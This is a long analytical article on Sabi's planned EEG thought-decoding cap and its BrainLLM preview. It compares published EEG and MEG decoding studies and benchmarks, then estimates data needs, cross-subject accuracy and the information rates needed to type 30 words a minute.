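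The model learns from labels which part of a brain recording matters. Engineers use recordings with known answers to train it to output a word, a speech sound or a language model's numerical representation of the word. If all of Sabi's recordings have useful labels, the company can train the model this way on every volunteer's data at once.

Finally, the engineers adapt the model to a new task or wearer. They can adjust all its parameters (full fine-tuning) or leave the inner layers unchanged and train only a simple final layer (linear probing). Liu and colleagues found that linear probing was often not enough, so a simple final layer cannot always use what a model learns by filling in missing pieces.

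Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Decoding in Context*, avoided retraining. They gave a general-purpose prediction model some labelled EEG examples together with each new recording, much as a chatbot can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The model had never been trained on EEG. With raw voltages as input, it averaged 47.9 percent on ten datasets. With a more suitable summary of each recording, such as its frequencies or the correlations between sensors, the average rose to 69.9 percent. The best competing model, which needed retraining, averaged 67.1 percent. Adapting a cap to its wearer may therefore take very little computing, but it would still take labelled examples.

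### What Sabi has disclosed about its model

Sabi calls its model the Brain Foundation Model and says it trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of labelled recordings. The company describes its collection as the world's largest neural decoding dataset, according to Deep Tech Week.

Sabi has not published the model's architecture or size, or said whether training includes a stage of predicting hidden pieces. It also hasn't explained what the volunteers did during the recordings or what the labels contain. It hasn't given a score for anyone outside the training data, which would be the most useful figure. Sabi could obtain one by training the model on 90 volunteers and testing it on ten others, first without calibration and then with 15 minutes of it.

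### A thousand hours each

The April coverage reported 100 volunteers. If they contributed equally, each wore a sensor cap for 1,000 hours, or 25 forty-hour weeks. A company with 50 recording stations running eight hours a day could collect all 100,000 hours in 250 days. At 20 dollars an hour, paying the volunteers would cost 2 million dollars. The total is therefore possible, though it would take a lot of each volunteer's time. Sabi may also be counting differently, for example by including recordings that other people made.

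If the figure is right, Sabi has far more data per person than any published study of words and EEG. Marquardt and colleagues' silent reader would cover 4.9 million words in 1,000 hours at the same pace. If the trend in their results continued that far, the decoder's advantage over chance in the top-ten test would rise from about 10 points to about 17. That would be a real improvement, but still far from accurate enough for typing.

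How useful the recorded hours are for decoding inner speech depends on their labels. Recordings of people listening, reading, typing or talking aloud have exact labels, but for a different activity. Recordings of people told to say words inwardly capture the right activity, but their labels are uncertain, as described earlier. Labels could also be much broader, such as "resting" or "imagining a hand movement". A collection could therefore be truthfully described as having 100,000 labelled hours even if only a few hundred were of inner speech.

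### Recordings from other sensors

According to Analytics Drift's newsletter *Today's signal*, Sabi built its dataset first, trained the model on it, and then designed sensors around what the model needed. If so, at least the early recordings came from other equipment. Sabi could have learned which sensor positions matter by removing sensors from those recordings and seeing how far accuracy fell, but it could not have measured the gain from a sensor array that did not yet exist.

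This puts Sabi's claims about its data in tension with its claims about its hardware, because a model trained on recordings from 64 or 256 electrodes has had no examples of the finer detail that 100,000 sensors might provide. Sabi could average groups of sensors to imitate an ordinary cap, which would make the old recordings useful, but the extra sensors would then do little except reduce noise. To use any finer detail, the model would need many hours of recordings from the new hat. Contactless sensors also respond differently to movement, so the model would need examples of that too. The plan to spend part of the October funding on more recordings would make sense for both reasons.

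There is good evidence that some learning carries over between devices. In *NeuralBench*, Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) took REVE, a foundation model trained only on EEG, and trained it further on MEG recordings of people typing. REVE then identified what they typed better than any other model in the comparison. This is encouraging for Sabi because magnetic and electrical sensors measure different things, although REVE did need labelled recordings from the new device.

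Other developers have built models that accept many electrode layouts. In *ZUNA*, Warner, Mago and colleagues describe a model with 380 million parameters that can clean up a recording and estimate what additional electrodes would have picked up. This could help Sabi combine old and new data. But the model infers the estimated channels only from the real ones and its training, so they can't replace measurements of fine detail.

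### Hemispheric's opposite choice

Hemispheric, a company in Tel Aviv, has also trained a large model on brain recordings, but from far more people. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's Descartes model has 6 billion parameters and was trained on 250,000 hours of recordings from more than 100,000 people. That is about 2.5 hours each. The company spent seven years collecting the data from paid volunteers in Asia, Israel and Boston, according to Australian Jewish News' *Mapping the mind*. The recordings may not all be EEG, because Ynetnews' *The Israeli startup that cracked the brain's code with AI* describes the data as a mixture that includes information about behaviour.

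Descartes produces measurements meant to help doctors assess conditions such as depression, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. The patient wears a dry EEG headset for 15 minutes while doing tasks on a phone. Hemispheric needs recordings from many people because a person with depression provides only one example of depression, however long the recording. A group of 100 volunteers would include about five people with a condition that affects one person in 20. A typing system needs examples of words instead, and one volunteer can supply thousands of those in an hour.

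Studies of language have used much smaller collections than either company has. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2024) combined nine sets of EEG or MEG recordings of people reading or listening. *LibriBrain* (2025) instead collected more than 50 hours of MEG from a single listener.

| Collection | People | Hours | Hours per person | What people did |
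|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabi | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | Undisclosed |
| Hemispheric | More than 100,000 | 250,000 | About 2.5 | Includes tasks for clinical measurement |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | 723 | 772 | About 1.1 | Read or listened |
| *LibriBrain* | 1 | More than 50 | More than 50 | Listened |
| Marquardt and colleagues | 1 | 49 | 49 | Read silently |

### More hours per person or more people?

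d'Ascoli and colleagues asked which matters more for decoding words. Their model ranked the 250 most common words in each collection, and they counted how often the right one was in the top ten. Accuracy did not consistently rise with a collection's total hours, but it tended to rise with the hours per person. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, researchers should record a few people many times instead of many people briefly.

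The evidence for that advice is weak. The trend only just reached statistical significance, and the nine collections differed in other ways. The collection with the most recording time per person (about 11 hours) used MEG and a varied set of Sherlock Holmes stories, while the one with the least (about 35 minutes) used EEG and only about 300 different sentences. MEG was much easier to decode than EEG across the study, so some of the apparent benefit of longer recordings may have come from better equipment or more varied text.

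When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained on recordings from more people in the same collection, accuracy also rose, with no clear sign of levelling off. By contrast, *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) reports no clear benefit from adding people to EEG training data, although more data overall did help. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the hours of recordings for both the single listener in *LibriBrain* and Marquardt and colleagues' silent reader.

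These findings mostly concern people whose recordings were already in the training data. d'Ascoli and colleagues' model has a separate set of parameters for each person, so it was decoding new sentences from people it had trained on. The number of people in the training data may matter more when a model decodes someone new. Cai and colleagues cite Bomatter and Gouk's finding that more recordings from the same small group do not necessarily make up for a lack of variety among participants.

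A simple calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose that each person's scalp pattern for a word consists of a shared pattern plus a personal deviation with variance *B*, and that every recording adds noise with variance *W*. If researchers average *n* recordings from each of *P* people and use the result to predict a new wearer's pattern, the expected squared error is

*B* + *B*/*P* + *W*/(*Pn*).

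The first term is the new wearer's own deviation, which data from other people can't reduce. With 100 volunteers, the second term is already only 1 percent of the first, so recording 100,000 people would barely help. The third term depends on the total number of recordings. On this model, 100 people are plenty for learning what everyone has in common, and calibration has to be used to learn how the new wearer differs.

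A large model could do better than an average by matching a new wearer to similar volunteers, but it would need enough volunteers to make a close match likely. If people differed in ten independent either-or ways, there would be 1,024 combinations, and 100 volunteers could cover fewer than a tenth of them. Hemispheric's 100,000 would provide an average of about 98 people for each. Sabi's collection therefore seems better suited to testing how well a cap can work for someone with many recordings in the training data than to making it work for someone with none.

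### Results on people absent from training

A cross-subject test measures how well a model works on people whose recordings it has not trained on. In the strictest version, researchers train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat this for each person. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) distinguishes cross-subject tests from tests on people already in the training data and from tests after a little calibration. A product could do well on either of those other tests and still fail for a new user who has not yet calibrated it.

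Banville and colleagues compared six foundation models with eight smaller networks on 36 EEG tasks. REVE, with 69.2 million parameters, ranked first, but the foundation models' overall advantage was small. CTNet, with only 150,000 parameters and no pretraining, came close to the leaders and rose to third place when the researchers added more datasets. Two standard BCI tasks, telling which movement someone was imagining and detecting the brain's response to an awaited event, proved very difficult across people. Scores were often close to those of a dummy model that always gave the most common answer.

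Foundation models did stand out at decoding sentences that people read and speech that they heard, with REVE performing best. For these tasks, however, the test held out only content, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data.

Other comparisons are more favourable to pretraining. In the cross-subject tests of *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), seven foundation models ranked above EEGConformer, a smaller network, after full fine-tuning. The best had an average rank of 4.51, against 8.24 for EEGConformer. Five still ranked above it with only a final layer trained. Decoding natural stimuli was among the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues also left out one person at a time and found that smaller models trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks.

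*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It covers more than 20,000 evaluations of 30 foundation models and 25 other decoders, and the foundation models won on most tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers also trained ten of the foundation models' networks from scratch. Pretraining added an average of 8.2 percentage points with all the labelled data available, but only 0.4 points with 2 percent of it. The researchers reduced the whole training set rather than one wearer's calibration data, so the result does not directly measure how well a cap would adapt to a new wearer. But it weakens the hope that pretraining makes labelled data almost unnecessary.

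Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining data with the same network. Increasing it from 600 to 30,000 hours raised scores by 6.69 points on familiar people and 4.22 points on new ones. The gain for new people was about 2.5 points per tenfold increase, so if the trend continued, going from 30,000 hours to Sabi's 100,000 would add about 1.3 points. Sabi's data could add more if its labels suit Sabi's task, since Chen's pretraining hours were unlabelled and the tests covered things like sleep, emotion and imagined movement. More parameters did not reliably help, as REVE's medium-sized version did better than its largest one.

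For imagined words, the best result for pretraining comes from Cai and colleagues' comparison. On five words from the 2020 BCI competition, where chance was 20 percent, a pretrained model called CSBrain scored 60.1 percent after fine-tuning, while a small network called EEGNet scored 27.4 percent. This seems to conflict with the earlier study of three public collections, in which a large pretrained model did no better than small ones, possibly because the earlier researchers trained only a final layer. Liu and colleagues found that to be a poor way of adapting such models. But EEGNet was also a weak baseline, since the competition's winner had reached 82.6 percent on its five words without a brain foundation model. Cai and colleagues also tested the models on new recordings, but not necessarily on new people.

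## BrainLLM: describing a thought instead of transcribing it

A cap might be useful even if it can't read a new wearer's words. BrainLLM, which Sabi previewed in early December 2026, is an attempt to describe what someone is thinking. Sabi recorded EEG from six people and gave the signals to a large language model. Visitors to the preview ask the model questions about what a person was imagining, such as whether the scene was indoors. Chhabra says that BrainLLM infers concepts and attributes and does not convert thoughts word by word. (An earlier research system that generates text from brain scans has the same name.)

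By early December, Sabi had published neither an accuracy figure for BrainLLM nor a description of how it had tested the answers. Yang and colleagues treat gaps like this as unknowns, because a missing control does not establish whether a system works.

### Three outputs from one thought

Suppose a wearer silently says "I should move the dentist to Friday" while picturing the waiting room and feeling uneasy. A decoder could produce any of three outputs.

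| Output | A correct result for this thought | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "I should move the dentist to Friday" | Any other wording, even with the same meaning |
| Category | "Indoors", from a choice of "indoors" or "outdoors" | "Outdoors" |
| Description | "Someone uneasy about an appointment, picturing a waiting room" | A matter of judgement; "a person sitting in a quiet room" is partly right |

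Success at one of these doesn't show that a system can do another. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit of information. Ten correct answers to unrelated, evenly balanced questions could identify one scene among 1,024, but they wouldn't include the word "Friday". A perfect transcript would include that word but leave out the waiting room and the unease. The outputs may also depend on different brain activity, and unease, like fatigue, usually lasts much longer than a silently spoken word.

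In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained very different scores for two of these outputs from the same recordings. Their system, SemKey, used EEG from people reading film reviews or Wikipedia articles. It correctly identified the kind of text 83.5 percent of the time, but recovered only 2.7 percent of the content words when generating the sentence.

### Fluent answers from an empty signal

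A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. In a system that also receives EEG, these probabilities depend on both the signal and the words so far. If the signal contains nothing useful, they depend only on the words, and the text is just as fluent.

Answers to factual questions can be just as misleading. Suppose 80 percent of the scenes people imagine are indoors, so the odds in favour of "indoors" are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the EEG. If the signal is uninformative, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and always answering "indoors" is the best strategy and scores 80 percent. An informative signal would change the odds, but not necessarily the best answer. For example, a signal that is twice as likely to come from an outdoor scene lowers the odds to 2 to 1, which still favours "indoors".

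Longer descriptions have more chances to seem right. "A quiet room, with a sense of something unfinished" could describe a dentist's waiting room, a bedroom or an office after hours. If the person who imagined the scene reads the description before judging it, they may well find a match.

In *From Neural Tokens to Language*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fluency depends little on the brain signal. They used existing EEG recordings of six people looking at pictures, which is easier to decode than imagining them, and trained a system to describe each picture in one sentence. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of a reference caption's content they preserved.

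| Input to the language model | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Real EEG | 4.78 | 1.93 |
| Shuffled EEG | 4.73 | 1.05 |
| EEG replaced with zeros | 4.66 | 1.63 |

Fluency hardly changed, so how natural the answers sounded gave no clue to whether the system was using the right recording. Adequacy did change, and shuffled EEG scored lower than zeros in place of EEG, presumably because a mismatched recording steers the system towards the wrong picture, while zeros produce something generic that is sometimes partly right. The real recordings therefore seem to have contributed something, although adequacy stayed near the bottom of the scale. An earlier system of this kind, described in *Thought2Text* (Mishra, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), scored 1.65 for adequacy with the same language model.

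There are two reasons to be cautious about the gain from real EEG. The test pictures were new to the system, but their recordings were not necessarily made at a different time from the training recordings, so data leakage may have contributed to the gain. The prompt also includes a category name, such as a type of object, which a separate classifier picks from the EEG. If that name stayed in the prompt when the researchers replaced the rest of the signal with zeros, it would explain why the system still did so well.

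### The 2024 noise test and what came after

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, found that models meant to turn EEG recorded during reading into text could reach their published scores without using the EEG. Using a public collection of recordings called ZuCo, they trained and tested each model on real EEG, on random numbers, and on one after training on the other, in both directions. On BLEU-1, roughly the share of generated words that also occur in the correct sentence, a model based on the language model BART scored 13.7 percent when trained and tested on EEG and 14.2 percent when trained and tested on random numbers. When someone had read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous, the version trained on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

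Earlier researchers had obtained much higher scores by using teacher forcing during testing, which gives the model the correct previous words, instead of its own output, before it predicts the next one. A model that has just received "once upon a" can continue with "time" without any brain signal. Teacher forcing raised the BART model's score to about 39 percent with EEG and to almost exactly the same score with random numbers. Futurism's April 2026 coverage of Sabi cited a peer-reviewed paper in *Scientific Reports* that likewise attributed the early promise of EEG-to-text models to memorised patterns.

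The criticism still held for ZuCo two years later. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the dataset and could not distinguish their scores with EEG from their scores with noise. They then recorded a new dataset with 128 electrodes. Participants read each sentence word by word and silently recalled it, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times over several days. The researchers trained each model to convert the EEG into a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning and measured its correlation with the sentence's actual representation, rather than scoring generated text. The correlations were between 0.09 and 0.17 with EEG and between 0.01 and 0.07 with noise.

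This looks like progress, but the noise scores need checking. All eight models have the same noise score on the new collection as on ZuCo, when given as percentages to two decimal places. That would be very unlikely if the researchers had measured them separately. Even if the results are correct, a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation, far too little to reconstruct a sentence.

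Wang and colleagues tried to make the language model depend on the EEG. Their system, SemKey, first estimates the sentence's topic and length, whether its tone is neutral, and how unpredictable its words are. It puts these estimates in the language model's prompt and also uses the EEG to help choose every word. When they replaced the EEG with noise, SemKey produced gibberish, and the share of content words it recovered fell from 2.71 to 0.04 percent.

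SemKey's output clearly depends on its input, which is an improvement. But an older model in the same comparison wrote the same sentence for every EEG recording and still recovered 2.04 percent of the content words, because some words are common. SemKey recovered less than one percentage point more. It did better when the researchers compared each generated sentence with 24 candidates, one of which was correct. The correct candidate was the closest match 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent by chance. Guessing with perfect knowledge of the topic would succeed only about 8 percent of the time, so SemKey probably recovered more than the topic.

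Another design, described in Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, uses MRI instead of EEG and uses the language model only to propose several candidate word sequences. The decoder predicts the brain response to each candidate and compares the predictions with the recorded response. If a recording is uninformative, no candidate should fit it much better than the others, so a developer could make the system answer "don't know" in such cases. That option would be valuable for BrainLLM too.

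### A fair test of BrainLLM

Sabi could run a convincing test with ordinary equipment and some new volunteers. Before each recording, the testers would randomly pick a scene from a set in which half are indoors. They would fix the questions and answers in advance and hide the answers from the model and from whoever scores it. Random scenes are less like everyday use than scenes the volunteers choose, but they prevent the model from scoring well by guessing what a volunteer usually imagines, such as a beach. Each question should also start a new conversation, because a model that has already answered "a kitchen" can answer "indoors" without further evidence.

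The number of trials matters because short demonstrations are easy to pass by luck. Someone guessing the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question would be right for all six people once in 64 tries. With ten unrelated questions of this kind, the chance of guessing at least one right for all six would be about 15 percent. If 80 percent of scenes were indoors, always answering "indoors" would be right for all six 26 percent of the time. With 200 separately imagined scenes, half of them indoors, a guesser would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of scoring 60 percent or more.

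The testers should then swap recordings between people, giving the model one person's EEG while asking about another person's scene. If accuracy did not fall to the level of guessing, the answers would not be coming from the EEG. But even if accuracy did fall, the model might only be recognising whose recording it has and repeating what that person usually imagines. Zhang and colleagues found that EEG recordings resemble each other most when they come from the same person on the same day, and that imagining the same sentence adds only a little to the resemblance. The testers should therefore also swap two recordings from the same person and session to check for this.

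Noise is a cruder control because a model may break down on it simply because its training data contained nothing like it. A collapse therefore does not prove that the model had been decoding thoughts from real EEG. Jo and colleagues ran a more informative version by training a model on noise from the start. Its score shows how much a model can achieve from the text alone.

Sabi should also publish the best score the same language model can get without EEG. In the SemKey study, Wang and colleagues gave 50 percent as the chance level for identifying the topic, because there were two topics. But Jo and colleagues counted the sentences in much of the same collection, and about three-quarters came from Wikipedia. If the test sentences had the same mix, always choosing Wikipedia would score about 75 percent without using EEG, and SemKey's advantage would fall from 33 points to 8 or 9. The participants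 also read the film reviews as a separate task, so the decoder could have recognised the task or the recording session instead of the topic.

Finally, the system needs to be tested on people it wasn't trained on. Sabi could hold out each of its six volunteers in turn, but success with all six would still leave a lot of doubt. A system that fails for one person in three would work for all six people in a random sample about 9 percent of the time.

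### When a rough description is enough

An AI assistant may not need a transcript of a thought to act on it. Bashkansky (2026) argues this in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. She works for Conduit, a rival company that is training thought-to-text models on brain data recorded without surgery. In a scene set in 2027, she looks at a chart made by an AI agent and is confused by its labels. Conduit's model combines her vague thoughts with what it has learned about language and about what she is likely to say, then sends the agent a request to relabel the chart. She never puts the request into words. Scenes like this, which Bashkansky calls optimistic but highly plausible, are a company employee's predictions rather than results.

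The idea is still reasonable. An assistant with access to the screen can rule out most requests in advance. If eight next steps are plausible, three correct yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one, and the wearer can reject a bad suggestion. Background knowledge that would spoil a test of BrainLLM is useful in a product like this. But an assistant without a cap could use the same knowledge, and might suggest relabelling the chart just because the labels are bad. The cap would be worth wearing only if its EEG noticeably improved the suggestions.

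Mistakes would also do more harm if the system acted on its own. In Bashkansky's scene, the device sends an instruction after each ten-second stretch of thought, and an eight-hour day has 2,880 such stretches. Suppose the wearer wants something done in 5 percent of them, and the device detects 90 percent of those wishes but also wrongly detects one in 10 percent of the other stretches. It would send about 130 wanted instructions and 274 unwanted ones. Asking the wearer to confirm each instruction would prevent the unwanted actions but interrupt the wearer about 400 times a day.

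## What 30 words a minute requires, and which methods come near it

Sabi's fifth premise is that the cap will be fast enough to use. Its April target was about 30 words a minute. TechSpot's *Typing with your brain* pointed out that this is slower than most people type. It would still help someone who can neither move nor speak a great deal. How hard the target is to reach depends on the accuracy required and the size of the vocabulary, and Sabi has given neither number.

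### Speed, errors and vocabulary

The cap's speed should be measured by how long a wearer takes to finish a correct message, since a program could print 30 random words a minute without reading any brain signals. Suppose the cap produces 30 words a minute and each wrong word takes five seconds to fix. If 5 percent of the words are wrong, each minute of output needs 7.5 seconds of corrections, and the real speed is about 27 words a minute. If 39 percent are wrong, the corrections take almost another minute, and the speed falls to about 15. A wearer who has to make the corrections with the same cap will also introduce new mistakes.

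How researchers count errors also matters. A decoder that gets 20 percent of letters wrong might make all its mistakes in a fifth of the words, or it might get one letter wrong in every five-letter word. Scores based on overlapping words can be even more misleading. Yang and colleagues give the example of NeuGPT, which generates text from MEG recordings. It improved on a measure of word overlap, but its character error rate was 99.8 percent.

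*A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) illustrates the effect of vocabulary size with a user who is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words. One decoder supports only 50 of them but never makes a mistake on those, while another supports all 1,000 and is right half the time. The user wants a word outside the first decoder's list 95 percent of the time, so that decoder conveys only 0.28 bits per word when averaged over all the words the user wants to say, compared with 3.98 for the second.

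Jayalath and colleagues applied this measure to real systems, using word frequencies in film and television subtitles to represent what people want to say. An implant from 2021 with a 50-word vocabulary conveyed 4.7 percent of the information in the words, even with help from a language model. An implant from 2024 with 125,000 words conveyed 93.7 percent. Decoders using MEG recordings of people listening to speech conveyed between 0.3 and 2.4 percent. The small implant vocabularies lacked most of the words people use, whereas the MEG decoders mainly failed to recognise words that were in their vocabularies. A larger vocabulary would therefore help a cap little until its decoder became more accurate.

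### From accuracy to bits a minute

The standard measure of speed in BCI research, which Wolpaw and others popularised from 1998, combines accuracy with the number of choices. Suppose that a user picks one of *N* equally likely options, and that the decoder is right with probability *P* and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other options. Each choice then conveys

log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)) bits.

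The first term is the information in a perfectly decoded choice, such as 1 bit for two options or 2 bits for four. The other terms subtract the information lost to errors. They are zero at perfect accuracy and cancel the first term at chance level, so guessing conveys no information at any speed. Multiplying the result by the number of choices per minute gives the information rate.

This formula suits Kwon and colleagues' MEG experiment with imagined digits because the ten digits were equally common. With *N* = 10 and *P* = 0.226, it gives 3.322 − 0.485 − 2.740, or about 0.097 bits per digit. Each trial lasted 1.5 seconds, so there were 40 trials a minute and the information rate was 3.9 bits a minute.

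Thirty words of five characters contain 150 characters. A letter picked at random from 26 would carry 4.7 bits, but English is predictable enough that each character adds only about one bit, a rough figure based on Claude Shannon's experiments on guessing the next letter. Sabi's target therefore requires about 150 bits a minute, roughly 40 times the 3.9 bits a minute from the imagined digits. Shannon's estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which would make the gap between 23-fold and 50-fold. At one bit per character, 3.9 bits a minute would produce less than one word a minute, even with ideal coding.

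Kwon and colleagues were not trying to maximize speed. Their decoder was a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer, and a better one might extract more from the same recordings. The man imagined each digit three times in 0.75 seconds, then rested for another 0.75 seconds. If one repetition had been enough, with no rest and no loss of accuracy, the rate would have been about 23 bits a minute. Even under these very generous assumptions, that is less than a sixth of what Sabi needs.

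Perfect accuracy alone would not have closed the gap either. One choice among ten carries at most 3.32 bits, so 40 digits a minute can convey at most 133 bits. Without the rest periods, the decoder would have to name about 78 percent of the digits correctly to reach 150 bits a minute. Some of the accuracy that Kwon and colleagues achieved may have come from the man seeing the digit on the screen.

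Sabi plans to use EEG, and the available numbers for EEG are lower. Suva and colleagues' decoder correctly identified which of four words a person was imagining 37.58 percent of the time, which works out to 0.056 bits per word. With 2.5 seconds of signal for each word and no pauses, that is 1.3 bits a minute. Even this figure is too high, because they picked the best test score.

A decoder could reach 150 bits a minute and still produce unreadable text. By the formula, a decoder that chose among 125,000 equally likely words and was right 35 percent of the time would convey about 5 bits per word, enough for the target at 30 words a minute, but about two words in three would be wrong. The formula measures the information an ideal code could recover from the output, and people don't compose their messages in such a code. It also gives rare words the same probability as common ones, which overstates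 how much information ordinary language contains.

### What a few commands need

Controlling an AI assistant with "trained mental signals", another of Sabi's planned uses, requires far fewer bits a minute than typing. A wearer who gives one of four commands five times a minute, with 90 percent accuracy, conveys 6.9 bits a minute, less than a twentieth of the typing target. The wearer can also trade speed for reliability by repeating a command. At the rate of the imagined digits, a single reliable yes or no would take at least ten trials, or 15 seconds, which would be far too slow for writing a letter but might be acceptable for confirming that the assistant should send one.

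A small vocabulary is also more useful if it suits the job. When Jayalath and colleagues replaced the subtitles with words chosen for communication aids, the share of information that one 50-word implant conveyed rose from 6.4 to 40.4 percent. In their tests with MEG recordings, choosing words that were both useful and easy to decode raised accuracy by up to 16.3 percent in relative terms, compared with using the most common words. Sabi could choose its commands the same way.

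The formula doesn't account for the cap having to recognise when the wearer isn't giving a command, which is harder when the cap is used for commands than in a typing test. Almost none of the wearer's thoughts in everyday use would be commands, whereas every trial in an experiment contains one of the options.

### Decoding typing from outside the head

Meta's Brain2Qwerty shows how much more information researchers can get without surgery when people move. *Nature Neuroscience* published the first version in 2026. In the experiment, 35 skilled typists read Spanish sentences of five to eight words, waited 1.5 seconds and typed them from memory without seeing the result. Each session used 128 different sentences. The MEG scanner had 306 channels and the EEG cap had 64, according to *DECOMEG*, the dataset description from BCBL, the research centre that ran the experiment.

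The average character error rate was 29 percent with MEG and 65 percent with EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. If the errors were independent, a five-letter word would be decoded correctly about 18 percent of the time with MEG and 0.5 percent with EEG. Only five volunteers did both MEG and EEG sessions, so differences between people may explain some of the gap. But the task was the same, and recording time per person was similar.

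The EEG result matters more for Sabi because its cap would also record EEG. The decoder got most of the letters wrong, even though these volunteers were moving their fingers on a known keyboard and the researchers could time the movements exactly. A denser cap with more data might do better, since 64 electrodes and less than an hour of recording per person are modest by Sabi's standards.

Volunteers were typing at about the pace Sabi is aiming for. The MEG dataset contains about 193,000 characters from 21.5 hours of recording, or about 150 characters (30 words) a minute. The rhythm of the keystrokes is unlikely to have given the letters away. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports a later test that replaced the MEG signal with synthetic data that kept the timing. Accuracy, averaged equally over 29 characters, fell from 34.9 to 6.8 percent, close to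 the chance level of 3.45 percent.

Putting 34.9 percent into the formula gives about 0.8 bits per character, or roughly 120 bits a minute at the volunteers' pace. This is approximate because letters are not equally common and the decoder's mistakes are not evenly spread. It is still about thirty times the rate for imagined digits with the same type of scanner. Sensors outside the head can therefore pick up nearly enough information for Sabi's target when the person is typing. The difference suggests that finger movements produce a much stronger or more consistent signal at the sensors than inner speech does.

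### The second version of Brain2Qwerty

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, June 2026) presented a second version. Nine people each spent ten hours in an MEG scanner and typed 22,000 sentences in total, hearing each one before typing it. The first version needed the exact time of every keystroke, but the new one locates the characters in a continuous stretch of signal. A decoder for inner speech would also have to do this, because inner speech provides no keystroke times.

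On average, 39 percent of the words were wrong, and for the best participant 22 percent. About half of that person's sentences had no more than one wrong word. A language model helped with whole words but not with letters, as the results for three ways of decoding the signal show:

| Decoding method | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signal without a language model | 55% | 28% |
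| Correction based on common letter sequences | 43% | 26% |
| Full second version, with a large language model | 39% | 31% |

The large language model makes more letter errors because it tends to produce a fluent sentence even when the signal doesn't support one. For one participant, the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". Such an error is harder to notice than a jumble of letters. Someone using such a system for messages would have to check every sentence, and the typing speed doesn't include that time.

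Meta calls the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", while The Decoder reports that it still lacks real-time capability. The system doesn't need keystroke times, which removes one obstacle to live use. But it reconstructs whole sentences, so it has to wait for at least part of a sentence before it can determine the words, and the text might not appear as the user types.

*Text Without Typing* reports that the character error rate before language correction fell from about 50 to 25 percent as the training set grew from about 20 to 90 hours, a drop of between 11 and 12 points per doubling. If the trend held for one more doubling, the error would be about 14 percent. The trend can't hold indefinitely, because the error would reach zero at about 400 hours. Sabi could reasonably take this as support for collecting more data, but the evidence comes from typing with MEG and doesn't yet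 extend to inner speech with EEG.

The number of sensors mattered much less. The Decoder reports that half of the scanner's sensors gave almost the full performance, so adding sensors is not always the best way to improve a decoder. Denser EEG could still help, since magnetic and electrical sensors record different patterns.

### Predicting the next keystrokes

Sabi has reportedly claimed that it can predict a person's next three or four keystrokes. If so, this would be the closest the company has come to a measurable result about text. At 150 characters a minute, keystrokes are 0.4 seconds apart, so the system would be predicting up to 1.6 seconds ahead, or up to 0.8 seconds for someone typing twice as fast.

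The idea is somewhat plausible, because people prepare finger movements before making them and skilled typists plan several letters at a time. Brain2Qwerty also relies mainly on activity in the motor cortex, according to The Decoder. But its EEG version got 65 percent of characters wrong even though it could use the signal from the keystroke itself, and predicting keystrokes that haven't happened yet should be harder. A system that predicted each letter correctly 35 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get four in a row right only 1.5 percent of the time.

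Text alone could raise that figure considerably. After "see you tomorr", any phone can predict the next two letters, and often the space and the word after it. A fair test would give one model the text typed so far and another the text plus the EEG, then measure how much the EEG adds. The testers should also record muscle activity in the forearms and neck, because someone about to press a key may already be tensing an arm or moving their eyes towards the keyboard, and a cap could pick up some of that.

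Even a large benefit from EEG would not show that the cap can read inner speech. To type "cat" by touch, a person presses "c" with the left middle finger, "a" with the left little finger and "t" with the left index finger. Saying "cat" silently doesn't require planning any of those movements. The left middle finger also presses "e" and "d", so a decoder trained on typing learns which finger is about to move and where, not how the word sounds. Kunz and colleagues' recordings from the hand area did not distinguish words, which also suggests that decoding finger movements is different from decoding inner speech.

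A wearer could imagine typing instead of speaking, but that would be a different product, and the wearer would have to spell out each word. It would also suit some users better than others. In *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues (2026) see "no clear path" from Meta's kind of decoding to use by patients who can't move their fingers.

However, *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an implant that lets paralysed people type by attempting to move their fingers. It worked well for two participants and needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. One of them reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with fewer than 2 percent of words wrong. Attempting to move the fingers, without actually moving them, can therefore be enough for typing if the electrodes are in the brain.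 Predicting keystrokes that people actually make does not show whether such attempts are also enough when the electrodes are outside the head.

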